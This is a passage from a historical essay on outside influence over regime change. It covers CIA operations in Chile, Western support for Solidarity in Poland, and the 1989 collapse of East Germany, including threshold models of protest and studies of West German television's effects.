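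Most of what the public knows about the American response comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975. The committee's staff report, which the Senate also printed in *Intelligence Activities*, found that the CIA had spent between $800,000 and $1 million to influence the election. The CIA estimated that Cuba had given Allende's campaign about $350,000.

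On 15 September President Richard Nixon told the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to help organise a military coup. The effort that followed had two parts. In Track I, American officials tried to persuade Chilean politicians to block Allende. Under the plan, Congress would elect the runner-up, Jorge Alessandri, who would resign at once so that the outgoing president, Eduardo Frei, could stand again. Officials set aside $250,000 but never spent it, because the only proposal was to bribe congressmen, which soon looked unworkable. The CIA counted 726 articles, broadcasts and similar items it had placed in the Latin American and European media. The United States also helped set off a financial panic. Frei still refused to interfere.

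Track II, which Nixon kept secret even from the American ambassador, was the direct approach to the army. Between 5 and 20 October the CIA made 21 contacts with army and police officers and promised strong American support to those who wanted a coup. The main obstacle was the army's commander-in-chief, General René Schneider, who held that soldiers must accept whatever Chile's Congress decided. On 22 October plotters shot Schneider while trying to kidnap him, and he died three days later.

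The CIA had given three weapons to plotters who planned to kidnap Schneider, but the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975) concluded that his killers apparently belonged to a different group. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA withheld from the committee records of $35,000 in "hush money" that helped the killers flee Chile. The payment ties the agency more closely to the killers than the committee knew, but it came after the shooting and does not show that the CIA ordered the attack.

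The killing rallied officers and politicians behind the constitution, the opposite of what the plotters wanted. The coup collapsed, and Congress confirmed Allende by a large majority on 24 October.

### Chile: money, credit and the coup of 1973

Three days after Allende took office, Nixon told his advisers, "If there is a way to bring A[llende] down, we should do it." In public, his administration promised correct relations. The National Security Archive found Nixon's remark in Helms's handwritten notes, which the White House had kept from the Church Committee.

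The committee put covert spending between 1970 and the coup at $8 million in its overview and about $7 million in its detailed account. More than half of the approved money went to opposition parties, which used it to fight elections and to buy radio stations and newspapers. The CIA also spent $1.5 million on *El Mercurio*, the country's largest newspaper. These subsidies sustained an existing opposition, as American support later did for dissidents in Poland. In its documents, the CIA credited the propaganda with a significant role in preparing the coup, but the agency was assessing its own project, which makes the claim less reliable.

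The United States also cut Chile's access to credit, on the figures that the U.S. Senate investigators collected:

| Source of money | Before Allende | Under Allende |
|---|---|---|
| US government aid | $35 million (1969) | $1.5 million (1971) |
| US Export-Import Bank credits | $29 million (1969) | None (1971) |
| Inter-American Development Bank loans | $46 million (1970) | $2 million (1972) |
| Short-term US commercial credit | About $300 million (Frei years) | About $30 million (1972) |

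Chile had bought its machinery and spare parts mainly from American firms. By late 1972 almost a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine were out of use for lack of parts or tires. But Chile obtained about $600 million in credits from Communist and Western countries in 1972, and the International Monetary Fund lent it some $90 million over two years. The government also did great damage to the economy by raising wages, holding down prices and printing money to cover its deficits. By the time of the coup, inflation was several hundred per cent a year.

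Strikes by truck owners in October 1972 and from July 1973 halted much of Chile's transport. The committee found that American officials had never approved money for the strikers, although one CIA-funded group passed them $2,800 against the agency's rules. The strikers could not have held out on union funds alone. The committee could not establish whether CIA money given to the opposition parties also reached them.

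The army changed its position during the winter of 1973. When a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace on 29 June, the commander-in-chief, General Carlos Prats, put the revolt down within hours. On 22 August the opposition majority in the lower house of Congress declared that the government had broken the constitution. Prats, who had lost the support of his generals, resigned the next day, and Augusto Pinochet replaced him. On 11 September all the armed services took part in a coup. Aircraft bombed the palace, and Allende killed himself inside it.

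The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States was directly involved in the 1973 coup in Chile. But the CIA was in contact with officers who were plotting, and received reports on their plans from July until September. It had also drawn up lists of people to arrest, which it said it never gave to the Chileans. In December 1971 it gave a Chilean officer a packet that included a forged letter, as part of a plan to persuade the army that Allende was helping Cuban agents spy on it. The committee thought the United States had probably given the impression that it would not disapprove of a coup.

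Documents released later have changed what is known about American intentions more than they have changed the finding on direct help. In a telephone call five days after the coup, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that the United States had not carried it out but had helped by creating the conditions. Kissinger was claiming credit with a president who wanted Allende gone. In its daily briefing for Nixon on the morning of 11 September, declassified in 2023, the CIA wrote that the officers might still lack a coordinated plan, which it is unlikely to have written if it was directing the coup.

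Probably fewer than a hundred people died in the fighting on 11 September. Chilean commissions later recognised more than 3,000 people whom the dictatorship killed or made to disappear by 1990, more than half of them before the end of 1973. The commissions also recognised tens of thousands of survivors of torture and political imprisonment.

### What moved the armies

Back in Washington in September 1953, Kermit Roosevelt told Eisenhower and his cabinet that TPAJAX had worked because the Iranian army and people supported it, and warned against expecting the same everywhere. Comparing attempts that failed with ones that succeeded supports him on the army:

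| Episode | Outside effort | The army | The government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 15–16 August 1953 | Decrees and an arrest plan | Loyal troops arrested the plotters | Survived |
| Iran, 19 August 1953 | Publicity for the decrees, help in raising crowds | Units joined the crowds | Fell |
| Guatemala, June 1954 | Exile force, aircraft, radio, naval searches | Refused to fight | Fell |
| Cuba, April 1961 | Exile force, aircraft, radio | Fought | Survived |
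| Chile, October 1970 | Direct encouragement of a coup | Most officers refused | Allende took office |
| Chile, September 1973 | Money for the opposition, credit squeeze | All services joined the coup | Fell |

The two Chilean rows are the most informative. In 1970 the CIA pressed officers directly for a coup but failed to get one. In 1973 the armed forces acted with no direct American help that anyone has found. By then they faced a ruined economy, a hostile Congress and a country close to violence. American policy had worsened the economy and helped to pay for the congressional opposition, so it probably made a coup more likely or brought it forward. It is uncertain whether the coup would have happened without that pressure, and the covert money alone probably did not decide it. Outsiders had the most influence over the army in Guatemala, where the officers were reacting to the United States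 itself. In Iran, outsiders created the crisis in which the army had to choose a side.

Allen Dulles, who directed the CIA during the Iranian and Guatemalan operations, ignored Roosevelt's warning. Koch writes that Guatemala seemed to show that a small paramilitary force could neutralise a hostile army. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, who had replaced the old Cuban army with his own. One of its commanders, Che Guevara, had been in Guatemala City when army officers deserted Árbenz. The exiles found no officer corps to frighten or win over, and Cuban forces defeated them in three days, killing more than a hundred and capturing nearly 1,200.

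## Western support for Solidarity in Poland

In the 1980s the CIA supported the Polish trade union Solidarity, a movement that already had millions of members. The agency had smaller aims than in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, and it neither sought a coup nor sent weapons. Solidarity went on to lead Eastern Europe's first non-Communist government since the 1940s, and some advocates of political warfare treat the operation as a model.

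### From the Gdańsk strikes to the election of 1989

Polish workers had revolted against Communist governments in 1956, 1970 and 1976. After the 1976 revolt, intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) to help workers the state was punishing. In August 1980 strikes spread to the shipyards of Gdańsk, where Lech Wałęsa, an electrician, became the strikers' leader. On 31 August the government agreed to allow independent unions. By the end of September, Solidarity had about ten million members in a country of some 36 million, according to *AFL-CIO Support for Solidarity* (Chenoweth, 2013). About a third of Communist party members had joined.

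Soviet leaders pressed the Polish party to suppress the union, and Soviet forces gathered near the border in December 1980 and again the following spring. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who became party leader in October 1981, suppressed the union with Polish forces. On the night of 12 December he declared martial law, and soldiers and police interned thousands of activists. Leaders who had escaped arrest formed an underground commission in 1982. Jaruzelski lifted martial law in July 1983 and released the last political prisoners in 1986, by which time many people thought Solidarity was finished.

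New strikes in the spring and summer of 1988 changed the party's mind. The interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, began meeting Wałęsa secretly, and formal negotiations, known as the Round Table, lasted from 6 February to 5 April 1989. The two sides agreed to legalise Solidarity and hold an election in June. The opposition could contest every seat in a new Senate but only 161 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. The historian Gregory Domber (2001), in *Solidarity's Coming Victory*, gives the results:

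| Chamber | Seats open to the opposition | Solidarity seats after 4 June | After the second round, 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sejm | 161 of 460 | 160 | 161 |
| Senate | 100 of 100 | 92 | 99 |

The party had also put 35 prominent figures on a national list with no opponents. They needed half the votes to win, and voters crossed out so many names that only two were elected. About 62 per cent of the electorate voted, according to a report from the time republished by AP (2014).

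In July parliament elected Jaruzelski president by a single vote. Two small parties that had always supported the Communists then changed sides, and on 24 August Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became prime minister.

### Money and printing presses

American unions were the first to send substantial help. Within a week of the Gdańsk agreement, their main federation, the AFL-CIO, opened a fund for Polish workers, although President Carter had asked it not to because he feared provoking Moscow. Solidarity chose what the money bought, down to the types of ink. After martial law, Solidarity members stranded in the West opened an office in Brussels. European unions provided most of its funding at first.

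On 4 November 1982, President Reagan approved a CIA programme, code-named QRHELPFUL, to give money and non-lethal equipment to moderate opposition groups in Poland. The aid was meant to help them organise, reach the public and press Jaruzelski to ease his repression. Nobody at the CIA or the White House expected the programme to overthrow him. The American security researcher Seth Jones describes the programme in CSIS's *Going on the Offensive*.

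The CIA tried to keep even Solidarity from knowing for certain that the agency was helping it, because proof would have let Jaruzelski present the union's leaders as foreign agents. The agency therefore paid publishers, philanthropists and smugglers in Western Europe, many of whom did not know whose money they were handling. Tomasz Kozłowski, a researcher at Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, says an émigré whom Jones calls "Stanisław Broda" shipped equipment to Sweden for repacking in containers labelled "tractor parts" or "fish products". Broda also had a refrigerated lorry with a hidden compartment for up to ten printing presses. He never told the CIA exactly whom he worked with or which routes he used.

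From 1984 the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a foundation that the US Congress finances to promote democracy abroad, also funded aid. It sent about $300,000 a year through the AFL-CIO to the Brussels office, which covered two-thirds of the office's budget. The same figure appears in LAWCHA's *Solidarity to Shock Therapy* (2022), an essay on American labour's role. Other grants supported underground publishers, prisoners' families, secret lectures and home screenings of banned films.

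In *Émigré Networks, the National Endowment for Democracy, and American Support to Solidarność*, Domber (2009) draws on the donors' files and interviews and finds that nearly everyone who got this aid across the border was Polish. Couriers usually carried about $500 each. One of them, Andrzej Paczkowski, could travel because he led the national mountaineering association and the sports ministry held his passport. Irena Lasota, an émigré in New York, emptied containers of chocolate syrup and refilled them with printing ink. Underground newspapers printed code words to tell donors that their money had arrived.

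The police seized some large shipments, including a convoy of three lorries. But a later parliamentary inquiry, cited by CSIS, concluded that almost all the money and nearly three-quarters of the equipment got through.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO workers' fund | September 1980 to late 1981 | About $250,000 |
| AFL-CIO workers' fund | After martial law | About $250,000 more |
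| French contribution to the Brussels office | From 1982 | About $1 million |
| CIA | 1983 | About $2 million |
| CIA | Whole programme, 1983–91 | About $20 million |
| NED | 1984 | Under $500,000 |
| NED | 1986 | Just over $900,000 |
| NED | 1987 and 1988 | About $1.9 million a year |
| NED | 1989 | Just over $3.3 million |

The AFL-CIO is often credited with providing a total of $4 million, but most of that was NED money, so adding the AFL-CIO and NED totals would count it twice. The CIA figures come from Jones's research and are hard to check because the agency had not acknowledged the programme when he published them. However, Domber had earlier reached a similar estimate of $2 million a year from published sources.

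Together the CIA and NED spent a little under $30 million over most of a decade, or about $3 for each member Solidarity had at its peak. That was too little to pay for a mass movement, but it could support a core of organisers and printers because dollars bought a lot in Poland. A 1987 grant report estimated that a family of five could live on $500 for about six months. At that rate, $2 million would have supported 2,000 families for a year. But only about half of the CIA's 1983 budget went on communications equipment, printing materials and prisoners' families. The rest paid for propaganda and for Solidarity members living abroad.

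### Radio, the Church and sanctions

Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station in Munich, gave the underground press more influence than its print runs alone could. Couriers took bulletins to the West, and announcers read them in Polish to a much larger audience. Chenoweth also credits the station with telling Poles about the foreign campaigns on their behalf.

The CIA had been giving Western books to Polish travellers since the 1950s. It distributed 32,215 this way in 1966 and 41,599 in 1969, and some of the readers later helped found KOR. C2C Journal's *Toppling a Communist Empire for $2.7 Million* (2025), a summary of a book review, credits smuggled books and printing supplies with fatally weakening the dictatorship. The books may well have influenced opposition leaders' thinking, but both the book programme and the broadcasts had been running for about three decades by 1989, so neither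 explains why the party gave way that year.

The Catholic Church gave the opposition protection that no foreign agency could supply. The Polish pope, John Paul II, drew enormous crowds when he visited in 1979, a year before Solidarity was founded. Churches later hosted banned lectures, and lorries delivering relief supplies to the Church's charities also carried dismantled printing presses. The Church was only partly an outside influence, though, because most Poles belonged to it and its clergy in Poland were Polish.

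Western governments also used credit to put pressure on Poland, but cautiously. After Poland declared martial law, Reagan cancelled a $100 million agricultural credit and suspended talks on the country's debt. In October 1982, when Poland's parliament outlawed Solidarity, he withdrew the country's favourable tariff status. The AFL-CIO's president, Lane Kirkland, wanted him to call in the whole debt, then more than $25 billion. Instead, in January 1982, Reagan had the US government cover $71 million that Poland owed to private banks. This was more than three times what the CIA spent on its whole programme to support Solidarity.

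Sanctions did not persuade the party to legalise Solidarity. Origins' *Poland Takes Charge of Its Own Revolution*, a review of Domber's later book, says that Jaruzelski turned to Western Europe for money and got some, though not enough. The sanctions may have helped to free prisoners, since the 1986 amnesty met one of Washington's conditions. Domber suggests another reason for the amnesty, that the government no longer felt threatened by the prisoners. Chenoweth writes that union lobbying kept some sanctions in place until Solidarity was legal again, but Reagan lifted the remaining economic sanctions in February 1987, more than a year before the strikes that forced the party to negotiate.

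### Jones, Domber and the order of events

The strongest claims for American influence treat Poland as part of a wider offensive. The National Interest's *How to Wage Political Warfare* (2018) argues that support for Solidarity, along with broadcasting, human-rights diplomacy and covert action elsewhere, threw the Kremlin off balance and made its empire harder to rule. Jones is more careful. He told Weiner, in *Helping the Poles Throw off Moscow’s Yoke*, that the CIA's money was crucial in 1983, when little other foreign help was arriving, but that it was "impossible to know how much it helped Solidarity survive and ultimately prosper". This admission carries more weight than his praise because he was promoting a book about the programme.

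Domber (2008), in *Supporting the Revolution*, calls America's role in Poland's transformation "very limited". In his later book, quoted in Kalinovsky (2018), *New Histories of the End of the Cold War*, he rejects "any direct American responsibility for the collapse of Communism" and emphasises the room that Soviet reforms created. Yet Domber also considers Western money essential to the opposition. When he asked the underground publisher Konstanty Gebert why the United States mattered, Gebert answered, "Money. We could not have done it on our own." Jones and Domber agree that aid helped to keep Solidarity going and that Poles won the victory. They differ mainly over how much credit Western funders deserve for 1989.

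The order of events supports Domber's view. Solidarity recruited its ten million members when it had almost no foreign money. Its underground leadership was in place months before Reagan approved the CIA programme. Solidarity then received aid for five years without gaining legal recognition. More than a third of NED's spending came in 1989, when the party was already negotiating or had lost the election.

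By 1988 the economy had been stagnating for years, and the government had raised prices sharply. Younger workers led that year's strikes, and the party needed someone with enough authority to calm the strikers. Moscow, which had demanded a crackdown in 1981, gave Jaruzelski much more freedom to reform after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In August 1989 the American ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, predicted that the Soviet Union would reluctantly accept a government led by Solidarity.

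Solidarity was far larger in 1981 than in 1989, but it lost in 1981 because the army and police obeyed Jaruzelski and Moscow supported him. This also counts against the idea that the opposition won in 1989 because it had grown strong enough to overpower the state. Solidarity's survival still mattered in 1988, because the party had already tried force and failed to get rid of the union.

American diplomats did not push for the Solidarity-led government that emerged in 1989. By early June the ambassador in Warsaw, John Davis, feared that too complete a Solidarity victory might provoke a coup or civil war. He advised Solidarity legislators, who had promised not to vote for Jaruzelski, that they could let him become president by staying away or abstaining. In July President George H. W. Bush urged Jaruzelski to run. When Solidarity tried to form a government in August, Kiszczak hinted that Washington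 should restrain it. Davis reported that this was "probably beyond our capacity". He had not expected the Communists' two allied parties to defect, and their defection made Mazowiecki prime minister.

### Poland without the aid

Without Western aid, the party would still have faced its debts, the strikes of 1988 and a Soviet leader unwilling to rescue it. The Church could still have mediated, and Wałęsa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1983, would still have been the country's best-known worker. The party would therefore probably have had to share power at about the same time. Hungary's Communists agreed to free elections in 1989 without facing an underground movement as large as Poland's, though they had Poland's example in front of them.

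The aid probably made more difference to who negotiated with the party. More than 60 per cent of NED's money for Poland went through Solidarity's channels, which let Wałęsa's moderates decide which other groups received foreign help. Rivals such as Fighting Solidarity wanted to overthrow the system, by violence if necessary. With fewer presses and less money, the moderates might have lost ground to these groups, or been too scattered to find candidates for 261 seats in the two months between the Round Table and the election. Domber doubts that Solidarity would have been strong enough in 1988 to act as the party's full partner without Western aid. Communist rule in Poland would probably have ended without the aid, but perhaps not through a negotiated settlement with Solidarity.

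## The collapse of East Germany in 1989

East Germany's opposition had few of the advantages that Solidarity had in Poland. In the summer of 1989 it had no mass membership, no nationally known leader and nothing like the foreign money and printing presses that had reached the Polish underground. The ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED), led by Erich Honecker, had a vast secret police, the Stasi, and more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were stationed in the country. Yet the party lost control of the streets in October and of its border in November. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle writes in *The Fall of the Wall* that the sudden collapse surprised both politicians and scholars.

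### Ballots, borders and embassies

On 7 May 1989 East Germans voted in local elections with a single list of candidates, and the authorities announced that 98.85 per cent had approved it. Church groups and other critics had watched the count at many polling stations. In the Berlin district of Weißensee they counted more than twice as many "no" votes as the authorities published. Many East Germans had long assumed that election results were false, and some now had figures to prove it.

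Five days before the vote, Hungary had begun to take down the fence on its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary on holiday, and that summer thousands went there hoping to reach the West. On 19 August about 600 of them ran across the border during the Pan-European Picnic. From 11 September the Hungarian government let all East Germans leave, in breach of an agreement with Honecker's government, and more than 10,000 crossed within three days.

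Others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw. On 30 September the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told several thousand people at the Prague embassy that they could leave. Honecker insisted that their trains cross East German territory, so that he could claim to be expelling them. On 3 October he ended visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia, and the next night crowds hoping to board the trains fought the police at Dresden's main station.

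### The Mondays in Leipzig

In Leipzig, critics of the government had been meeting for years at Monday "prayers for peace" in St Nicholas' Church. The emigration brought many more people there, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*, an account by the museum in the city's former Stasi headquarters. The turnout figures in the table are all estimates. Those up to 23 October come from bpb's *Zur Geschichte der Montagsdemonstrationen in Leipzig*, a teaching guide from Germany's civic education agency. German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* gives a lower estimate for that day. The last figure comes from *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997).

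| Monday | Demonstrators | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Police hold back during the Leipzig trade fair |
| 11 September | No figure | Police arrest 120 people |
| 18 September | Hundreds | Police make many more arrests |
| 25 September | 5,000–8,000 | First march on the ring road takes police by surprise |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 | Police use batons and dogs |
| 9 October | 70,000 | Security forces withdraw |
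| 16 October | 120,000 | East German television first reports the marches |
| 23 October | 250,000–300,000 | Marchers oppose Honecker's successor |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | Highest turnout |

Many people expected bloodshed at the Leipzig march on 9 October. The SED had publicly defended the Chinese government's killing of protesters in Beijing that June. Three days before the march, a Leipzig newspaper printed a threatening letter from a militia commander. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, a history of the day, the party had commissioned the letter. About 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in the city.

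The local commanders had no order from Berlin to attack a crowd of that size. Three Leipzig party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in a public appeal for calm. The district's acting party chief telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, but by the time Krenz called back, the security forces had withdrawn and the marchers were well on their way round the ring road.

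The officials chose not to start a battle they might lose that evening, but they had not chosen reform. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* notes that the SED went on preparing to end the demonstrations by force. According to Opp, Voss and Gern's *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group had organised the march, so the officials could not have stopped it by arresting organisers.

Nobody disputes that the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Soviet ambassador, Vyacheslav Kochemasov, later recalled urging their commander to keep them there and avoid manoeuvres, though he had reason to present himself as a peacemaker. An essay from the Carnegie Council explains that earlier Soviet leaders had treated a threat to any East European Communist government as a threat to their own security. In 1953, Soviet tanks had put down an East German uprising. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, Honecker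 could no longer count on Soviet military help.

### The press conference of 9 November

The Politburo replaced Honecker with Krenz on 18 October, but the marches grew and emigration continued. On 9 November the government approved new rules that let citizens get visas to travel or emigrate without the usual conditions. Officials meant to start issuing the visas in an orderly way the next morning.

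Günter Schabowski, the party's spokesman, had missed the discussion. He read the rules out at a televised press conference shortly before seven that evening. A journalist asked when they took effect, and he said immediately. West German television led its eight o'clock news with the story. At about 10:40 pm a West German presenter announced that the gates in the Wall were wide open, while guards at most crossings were still turning people back. Thousands of East Berliners went to see for themselves. At about 11:30 pm Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at the Bornholmer Straße crossing, gave up waiting for useful instructions and opened it.

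The government failed to restore control the next day. The Cato Institute's *Who Really Tore Down the Berlin Wall?* includes the historian Mary Sarotte's estimate that as many as three million East Germans visited the West within three days. East Germans voted in a free election in March 1990, and their country joined West Germany that October.

### Hidden preferences

Before East Germany's government fell, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) had explained how a government could collapse like this. He presented the paper, *Sparks and prairie fires*, in March 1988, using the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as his cases. Kuran argues that people who dislike their government hide their views while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. This misleads the rulers, foreign intelligence services and the dissatisfied themselves, who may each think that few others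 agree with them.

In the model, a person's private preference is a number *x* between 0, the government's programme, and 1, the opposition's. *S* is the share of society that the person expects to support the opposition openly. The person compares two payoffs:

- from supporting the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
- from supporting the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

The first term in each payoff is the reward for being on that side, such as safety and company, which grows with the side's size. The second is the satisfaction of being honest. As *S* rises, the payoff for supporting the government falls and the payoff for opposing it rises, so people with milder objections to the government change sides. Each person has a threshold, the level of visible opposition at which they will join.

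Suppose each of ten neighbours will protest only if a certain number of others are already protesting, and these thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 7 and 10. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody protests, although nine of the ten would if enough others did. Then the son of one of the neighbours with a threshold of 1 leaves through Hungary, and that neighbour's threshold drops to 0.

| Number protesting in week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
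|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One neighbour's threshold falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| The same, but another's threshold is 3, not 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, the protest spreads to everyone but the neighbour with a threshold of 10, who might be a party official. In the third, one neighbour is slightly more cautious and the protest stops at two. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, describe the same problem in groups of 100, where almost identical average thresholds can produce very different turnouts. A foreign power that knew most East Germans were unhappy would still not have known whether a given incident would start a revolution.

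### Lohmann's cascade

In Kuran's account, people join protests because larger crowds make joining safer and more rewarding. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, by Lohmann, argues that people also learn from the size of the crowd. Leipzigers knew their own bad experiences of the regime but not how common such experiences were. When more people marched than expected, those at home learned that discontent was widespread, and they learned most when the marchers were ordinary citizens rather than known dissidents. Each Monday's march could therefore change what people believed before the next one. Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, and argues that they faded once people had little left to learn from them.

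Kuran and Lohmann also disagree about motives. Kuran assumes that people ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is so small. Lohmann thinks that a chance of making the difference can be reason enough to march. Her 1997 article gives an example with ten people, of whom three must protest to bring down the regime. Success is worth 1 to everybody, and the burden of protesting is a random number between 0 and 1 for each person. The model has three equilibria, or patterns of behaviour that nobody has a reason to leave. In the first, nobody protests. In the second, each person has about a 3.6 per cent chance of protesting, and the regime falls about 0.5 per cent of the time. In the third, each person has about a 28 per cent chance of protesting, and the regime falls about 57 per cent of the time, although the people, burdens and grievances are the same as in the second.

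Surveys cannot easily settle the disagreement. Opp, Voss and Gern questioned 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation mattered. Lohmann objects that by then they knew the protests had succeeded.

It is also hard to know how much discontent East Germans were hiding. When East German researchers surveyed young people anonymously in the winter of 1988–89, 78 per cent said they felt closely attached to East Germany, and about two-thirds said that political power was exercised in ways consistent with their views. Either many of them concealed their opinions even in an anonymous survey, or opinions changed greatly within a year. If opinions changed, the emigration in the summer of 1989 and the marches that autumn created opposition as well as exposing it.

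### Television before the crisis

That questionnaire is also the basis of the best-known study of West German television. By the 1980s about 85 to 90 per cent of East Germans watched it regularly, and many scholars believed it had undermined the regime. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district in the south-east and parts of the north-east. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this gap in coverage to separate the effect of television from the tendency of discontented people to watch it.

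Kern and Hainmueller had answers from 3,564 people in eight districts, with an average age of 23. About 98 per cent of those outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, against 32 per cent in Dresden. They divided the difference in support for the regime between the two groups by this difference in viewing, which was 66 percentage points. The result estimates the effect of West German television on people who would watch it if they had a signal and would not if they lacked one. For attachment to East Germany, measured on a four-point scale, a gap of roughly 0.14 points between the groups gives an estimated effect of 0.22 points.

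Contrary to what most scholars expected, watching West German television raised support for the East German regime. The increase was 0.19 to 0.26 points on three questions, after controlling for age, family background and other traits. Kern and Hainmueller put this at 11 to 15 per cent, though dividing their estimates by the average answers gives only 7 to 9 per cent. They think the main reason is escapism. Viewers watched mostly for entertainment and were 0.4 points more satisfied with their leisure on a five-point scale. Television may also have put them off West Germany by showing unemployment and crime, but the evidence for that is weaker.

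Applications to emigrate fit this finding. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without West German television had 6.03 applications a year per 1,000 residents, while those with full or partial reception had 2.82. But this comparison covers only 16 counties, and television was not the only influence, since East Berlin had good reception and still had the second-highest rate of the eight districts in 1988.

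Some officials reached the same conclusion as Kern and Hainmueller. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials told their superiors that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. They were pleading to keep the dish, so they may have exaggerated. Still, in August 1988 the Politburo lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

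The study's main weakness is that nearly all the people without a signal came from one district, Dresden. It might have differed from the other districts in some unmeasured way, although it resembled them in living conditions and in its votes in 1946. A survey from 1984 gave similar results, including when Kern and Hainmueller replaced the Dresden respondents with 167 people from Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception. The data include no older people. The main survey ended months before the crisis, so it cannot show what effect television had once there were protests to report.

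### Television and the spread of protest

Kern (2011), in the later study *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched counties without West German television to similar counties with it and found no evidence that television made protest spread faster or further. He then repeated the test on a larger scale with Charles Crabtree and David Darmofal, as they describe in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They calculated signal strength from terrain and transmitter data and compared it with 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, taken largely from police and Stasi records. After adjusting for more than 20 differences between counties, they found that access to West German television made no detectable difference to the likelihood of protest, either in the weeks before the Wall opened or in those after.

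These studies compare places, so they can miss an effect that West German television had on the whole country. Viewers in Leipzig could telephone relatives in Dresden, which had almost no West German television but where the crowd at the station on 4 October had still learned about the refugee trains. Western radio reached areas that West German television did not, and from 16 October East German television was reporting the marches too. West Germans had also been visiting in large numbers since a policy change in 1972. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann 2018) attributes a large influence on East Germans' values to these visits.

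Marko Grdešić, in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990* (2014), compared points in time instead of places. He found that more West German coverage of protests was associated with more protest in the first phase of the revolution. His method can detect a nationwide effect that the county comparisons would miss, but it is worse at separating cause from effect, because journalists report more on a movement that is already growing.

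A later study, summarised in PoliSciData's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability*, combined weekly approval surveys by East German state television with daily data on West German newscasts. It found that censoring the emigration crisis increased public disapproval, presumably because viewers could see on West German television what East German television left out. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff found no evidence that an American radio station in Berlin had spread the 1953 uprising, although both sides in the Cold War believed it had. They think personal ties did more to spread it.

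Television could have calmed people in ordinary years and still spread news in a crisis. Similarly, according to the preface to Buhl's study of West German television, written soon after the events, Western news prepared East Germans for change and sped up the revolution but did not set it off. The county studies cast doubt even on whether it sped up the revolution, at least until the night of 9 November, when premature reports of an open border helped bring out the crowds that opened it.

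### What West Germany wanted

The two West German public channels, ARD and ZDF, made their programmes mainly for West Germans, unlike Radio Free Europe, which broadcast for listeners in the East. The West German signal happened to cross the border, and dissidents used some programmes that covered East German politics closely. On 9 October two East Berliners, Siegbert Schefke and Aram Radomski, secretly filmed the Leipzig march from a church tower. A West German journalist smuggled the tape out, and ARD showed it the next day. The broadcast helped the opposition, but it was journalism, not part of a government plan to overthrow the SED.

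West Germany's constitution committed it to reunification, and its law treated East Germans as citizens, which is why its embassies took them in. But its governments had spent two decades dealing with the SED's leaders and trying to make life under them easier. They guaranteed nearly two billion marks in bank loans to East Germany in 1983 and 1984, and received Honecker in Bonn in 1987. Western observers thought the rivalry between the blocs was permanent, and according to FPRI's *The Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2013), nobody imagined that one side would disappear. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was at a dinner in Warsaw when the Wall opened.

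West Germany used money as a political tool that autumn. It gave Hungary a credit of 500 million marks after Hungary opened its border, though the Hungarian prime minister, Miklós Németh, denied opening it in exchange for money. On 30 October East Germany's chief planner warned the Politburo that just to stop the country's foreign debt from growing, it would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 per cent in 1990. A week later East Germany's negotiator asked Bonn for about ten billion marks in new credits. Kohl replied publicly on 8 November that large-scale aid depended on the SED giving up its monopoly of power and allowing free elections.

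Kohl's demand came too late to explain the collapse. By then Honecker had fallen and hundreds of thousands of people were marching, and the Wall opened the next day because of a mistake. However, the refusal of aid left Krenz with little chance of recovering, and Kohl greatly influenced how unification happened in 1990.

East Germany's allies made the outside decisions that mattered most before November. If Hungary had kept its border shut, there would have been no mass flight in September to bring new people to the Leipzig marches, and the SED might have lasted until a later crisis. The marches could also have ended as the 1953 uprising did if Gorbachev had been willing to use the Soviet garrison.

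## The color revolutions in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan

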